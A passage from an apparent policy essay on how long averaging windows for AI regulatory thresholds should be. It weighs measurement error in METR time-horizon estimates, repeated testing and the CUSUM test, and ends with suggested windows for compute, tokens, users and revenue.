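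A rapidly growing company will therefore cross the threshold and stay above it, perhaps after one or two contradictory readings, so it gains very little from a long averaging window.

Measures of what models can do have far larger errors. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in early 2026. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is well over a year of progress at recent rates.

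Averaging over time is a poor remedy for measurement error. An unchanged model's ability stays the same, so a tester can take another reading without waiting six months, and the largest errors would recur in every reading. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven. Under a legal threshold of eight hours, the model's status would have depended on which tasks the tester used. At a four-month doubling time, the difference equals three months of growth, slightly more than the delay from a six-month average.

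*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and also found the trend more reliable than individual horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore reliable enough for choosing a window, but designating a company on the basis of a single horizon would be risky.

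The noise also depends on where the threshold lies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so a small improvement or a little luck can move a model's horizon a long way in that range. A threshold of ten minutes would therefore cause more accidental changes of status than one of several hours, provided the testers had enough long tasks.

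A rule designed for fast growth also has to work when growth slows. ChatGPT search was doubling its EU users about every four months in mid-2025 and every 27 months a year later. A service that slows like that just above a threshold starts to behave like the bank, and random swings can again change its status for years.

### Repeating the test instead of waiting

Repeating tests on one date reduces noise without the delay of averaging over time, but rerunning the same tasks reduces uncertainty only for those on which the model's results vary. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on another third and always failed on the rest.

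Suppose chance differences between runs cause an error of 15%, and the choice of tasks causes an independent error of 30%. A single test has a combined error of √(15² + 30²) = 34%. Nine runs on the same tasks reduce it only to 30%. Four separate sets of tasks with one run each reduce it to 17%. The extra sets cost money to build but add almost no time. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, during which a quantity that doubles every four months grows by less than 10%.

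The next table compares this approach with waiting. It assumes a threshold of 100, monthly tests, and independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. One entity has a steady true value of 90, so it should stay out of the category. The other's value doubles every four months, and its columns leave out the errors.

| Entry test | Chance that the entity at 90 passes in a given month | Extra delay for the growing entity | Growth in that time |
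|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 16% | None | None |
| Average of four test sets on one date | 2.3% | Under a month | Under 1.2-fold |
| Average of three monthly readings | 4.2% | 0.9 months | 1.2-fold |
| Three monthly readings in a row | 0.4% | 2 months | 1.4-fold |
| Average of 12 monthly readings | 0.03% | 4.5 months | 2.2-fold |

Using four test sets on one date prevents mistaken entry better than a three-month average does, with no more delay. The twelve-month average reduces mistaken entry from 2% to almost zero, but it lets a growing entity more than double before designation, which few categories would justify.

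Slow exit after fast entry, as in the Digital Services Act, is a sensible addition, but it prolongs every mistaken entry. Suppose the entity at 90 leaves only after 12 monthly readings in a row below 100. If one reading is enough to enter, the entity is wrongly designated 87% of the time. Using four test sets on each date, for both entry and exit, reduces this to 24%. Slow exit therefore works much better with a reliable entry test, although neither helps against an error that affects all four sets in the same way.

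Provisional duties phase in the consequences of designation without improving the test. The first reading above the threshold could trigger only light duties, such as reporting serious incidents and keeping records. A second reading above it three months later would confirm the status and start the audits. At a four-month doubling time, the quantity grows 1.7-fold between the two readings, but the public already has some protection. A company whose second reading is below the threshold has lost little. This approach works well when the duties are easy to separate, and less well when the main obligation is a single burdensome one.

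### Adding up the excess

A consecutive-period rule wastes information. It treats a reading of 101 like one of 180, and it forgets four high readings as soon as one falls slightly short. E. S. Page, a British statistician, proposed a better method for factory inspection in 1954. His cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the readings exceed a reference value, and never lets that total fall below zero:

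new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + reading − reference value).

The test raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The reference value is usually halfway between a level the inspector accepts and one the inspector wants to detect quickly. The example below uses seven readings, a reference value of 100 and a limit of 17.

| Reading | Excess over 100 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | −3 | 0 |
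| 104 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | −1 | 3 |
| 103 | 3 | 6 |
| 107 | 7 | 13 |
| 98 | −2 | 11 |
| 110 | 10 | 21 |

The total passes 17 at the seventh reading, so the entity enters the category. The reading of 98 reduced the total by two points without resetting it to zero. Under a rule requiring four consecutive readings above 100, that reading would have reset the count, and the entity would still need three more readings above 100.

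The limit sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. The next figures apply a standard approximation to the earlier entity. Its true size is 98, with a standard deviation of 5, and may later grow to 104.

| Limit | Average time to a false alarm at 98 | Average delay after a rise to 104 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 readings | 3.2 readings |
| 17 | 106 readings | 4.9 readings |
| 25 | 415 readings | 6.9 readings |

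With a limit of 17, the CUSUM makes about as many mistakes as the rule requiring four readings in a row, but detects the rise in 4.9 readings instead of 7.5. The advantage is larger for fast growth. If a quantity reaches exactly 100 and keeps doubling every four months, the next monthly reading is 119, and the excess of 19 alone passes the limit. The four-in-a-row rule takes three months longer, by which time the quantity has reached 200.

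One drawback of the test is that it accumulates a constant bias as readily as a real excess. If the measurements overstate everything by 5%, the entity at 98 has readings around 103, and the total passes 17 after about six months. Positively correlated errors also cause more false alarms than the table shows. Finally, the limit makes explicit how many mistaken designations legislators would accept to shorten the delay by a month, which they may prefer to leave vague.

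A company can check the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, so complexity is not a strong objection to the test. But the test needs frequent readings, and no current AI law provides for collecting them. It would be of little use for annual revenue.

### The case for longer windows

The best argument for long windows is that the people who have to comply need months to prepare, however quickly the models improve, and can't plan around a status that depends on last month's figures. Courts will also more readily uphold a decision based on a year of evidence. Good data are also scarce. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in its January set, and in May it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities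 are getting harder to measure. With so little evidence, a regulator might reasonably prefer to wait for more.

Companies need time to plan, but averaging is a bad way to provide it. During the five months by which a twelve-month average lags, the company has no duties and no certainty about when they will begin. Requiring notice before the threshold is more useful. If a company must notify the regulator when it reaches a quarter of the threshold, it has two doublings left. Those take between 7 and 11 months using METR's interval for task length since 2023, or just under six months if the faster rate since 2024 continues. The company can prepare in that time, and the duties can apply as soon as it reaches the threshold. If it stops growing before then, it will have spent some money on preparation, but less than a mistaken designation would cost.

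Scarce data justify a long window only if the older readings measure the same thing as the newer ones. This is roughly true of users and revenue, but a test result from a year ago usually concerns a different model, and at a four-month doubling time its value was an eighth of the present one. Including it makes the average steadier but too low. If only annual data exist, a regulator could correct for the lag by lowering the threshold. At a four-month doubling time, a measure that has reached 100 has a twelve-month average of 42. But a threshold of 42 would also catch a company that had stopped growing at 50, half the intended size, so the correction works only while the growth continues.

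Slow regulatory decisions make short windows less effective, but they are hardly a reason to add more delay. The European Commission took ten months to decide that ChatGPT was a search engine. A measure that doubles every four months grows 5.7-fold in that time. The further 2.7 months lost to a six-month average bring the growth to 9-fold, about 60% more.

Longer windows would also do less harm if AI's practical abilities grew more slowly than its benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that they do. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own staff's work, and the horizons OpenAI measured grew much more slowly between June and October. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports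 a similar split within METR's update: progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check, but when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

If practical ability doubles every twelve months instead of every four, a six-month average lets it get 18% above the threshold, not 61%. That is a fair argument for a longer window on such a measure, though four months of one company's data can't establish a trend. The 33-fold gap in level between benchmark tasks and office work matters more. It equals about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time, so a legislator's choice between the two changes the date of designation by more than any window in the tables above. A computer can also check some dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software, and for these the faster measure is the relevant one.

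### Windows by type of measure

The following suggestions assume that a regulator can tolerate a quantity being about 20% to 30% above the threshold because of averaging, that the growth rates above continue, and that usage data arrive at least monthly and revenue data at least quarterly. The doubling time for revenue is also an assumption.

| Measure | Assumed doubling time | Averaging window | Other protection |
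|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of one model | 5 months | None | Notification from the training plan, one prescribed method of estimation |
| Tokens processed each month | 2 to 6 months | 1 to 3 months | A year below the threshold to leave |
| Task length and similar test results | 3 to 5 months | None | Several sets of tasks on one date, another test after each major update |
| Users | 4 to 20 months | 3 months | Monthly figures, a year below the threshold to leave |
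| Revenue | 12 months or longer | 6 to 12 months | A lower exit threshold |

A model's training compute can't fall, so it doesn't need an averaging window. User counts are the hardest case, because one law has to cover both a new service whose users double in four months and a mature one whose users take years to double. With a three-month window, the new service is 28% above the threshold by the time its average reaches it, and the mature service is about 6% above. A six-month window would suit the mature service slightly better but let the new one get 61% above. Three months is the safer choice if losing the designation takes a year, because that delay already protects a mature service from repeated changes in status.

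For revenue, a twelve-month window is at the upper end of what the assumptions allow. If revenue doubles every twelve months, this window lets it run 39% above the threshold, which is more than the stated tolerance, but it also removes seasonal swings and fits how companies keep accounts. Recalculating the figure every quarter would avoid SB 53's additional wait until January.

These windows would be too long if growth sped up. With a two-month doubling time, a three-month average lets a quantity get 61% above the threshold before the average reaches it, the same overshoot as a six-month average with a four-month doubling time. A law could avoid predicting the growth rate by setting the window at half the measured doubling time, rounded to whole months, and having the regulator update it once a year. Companies would then know the window for the coming year, and it would automatically lengthen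 if growth slowed and shorten if growth sped up.
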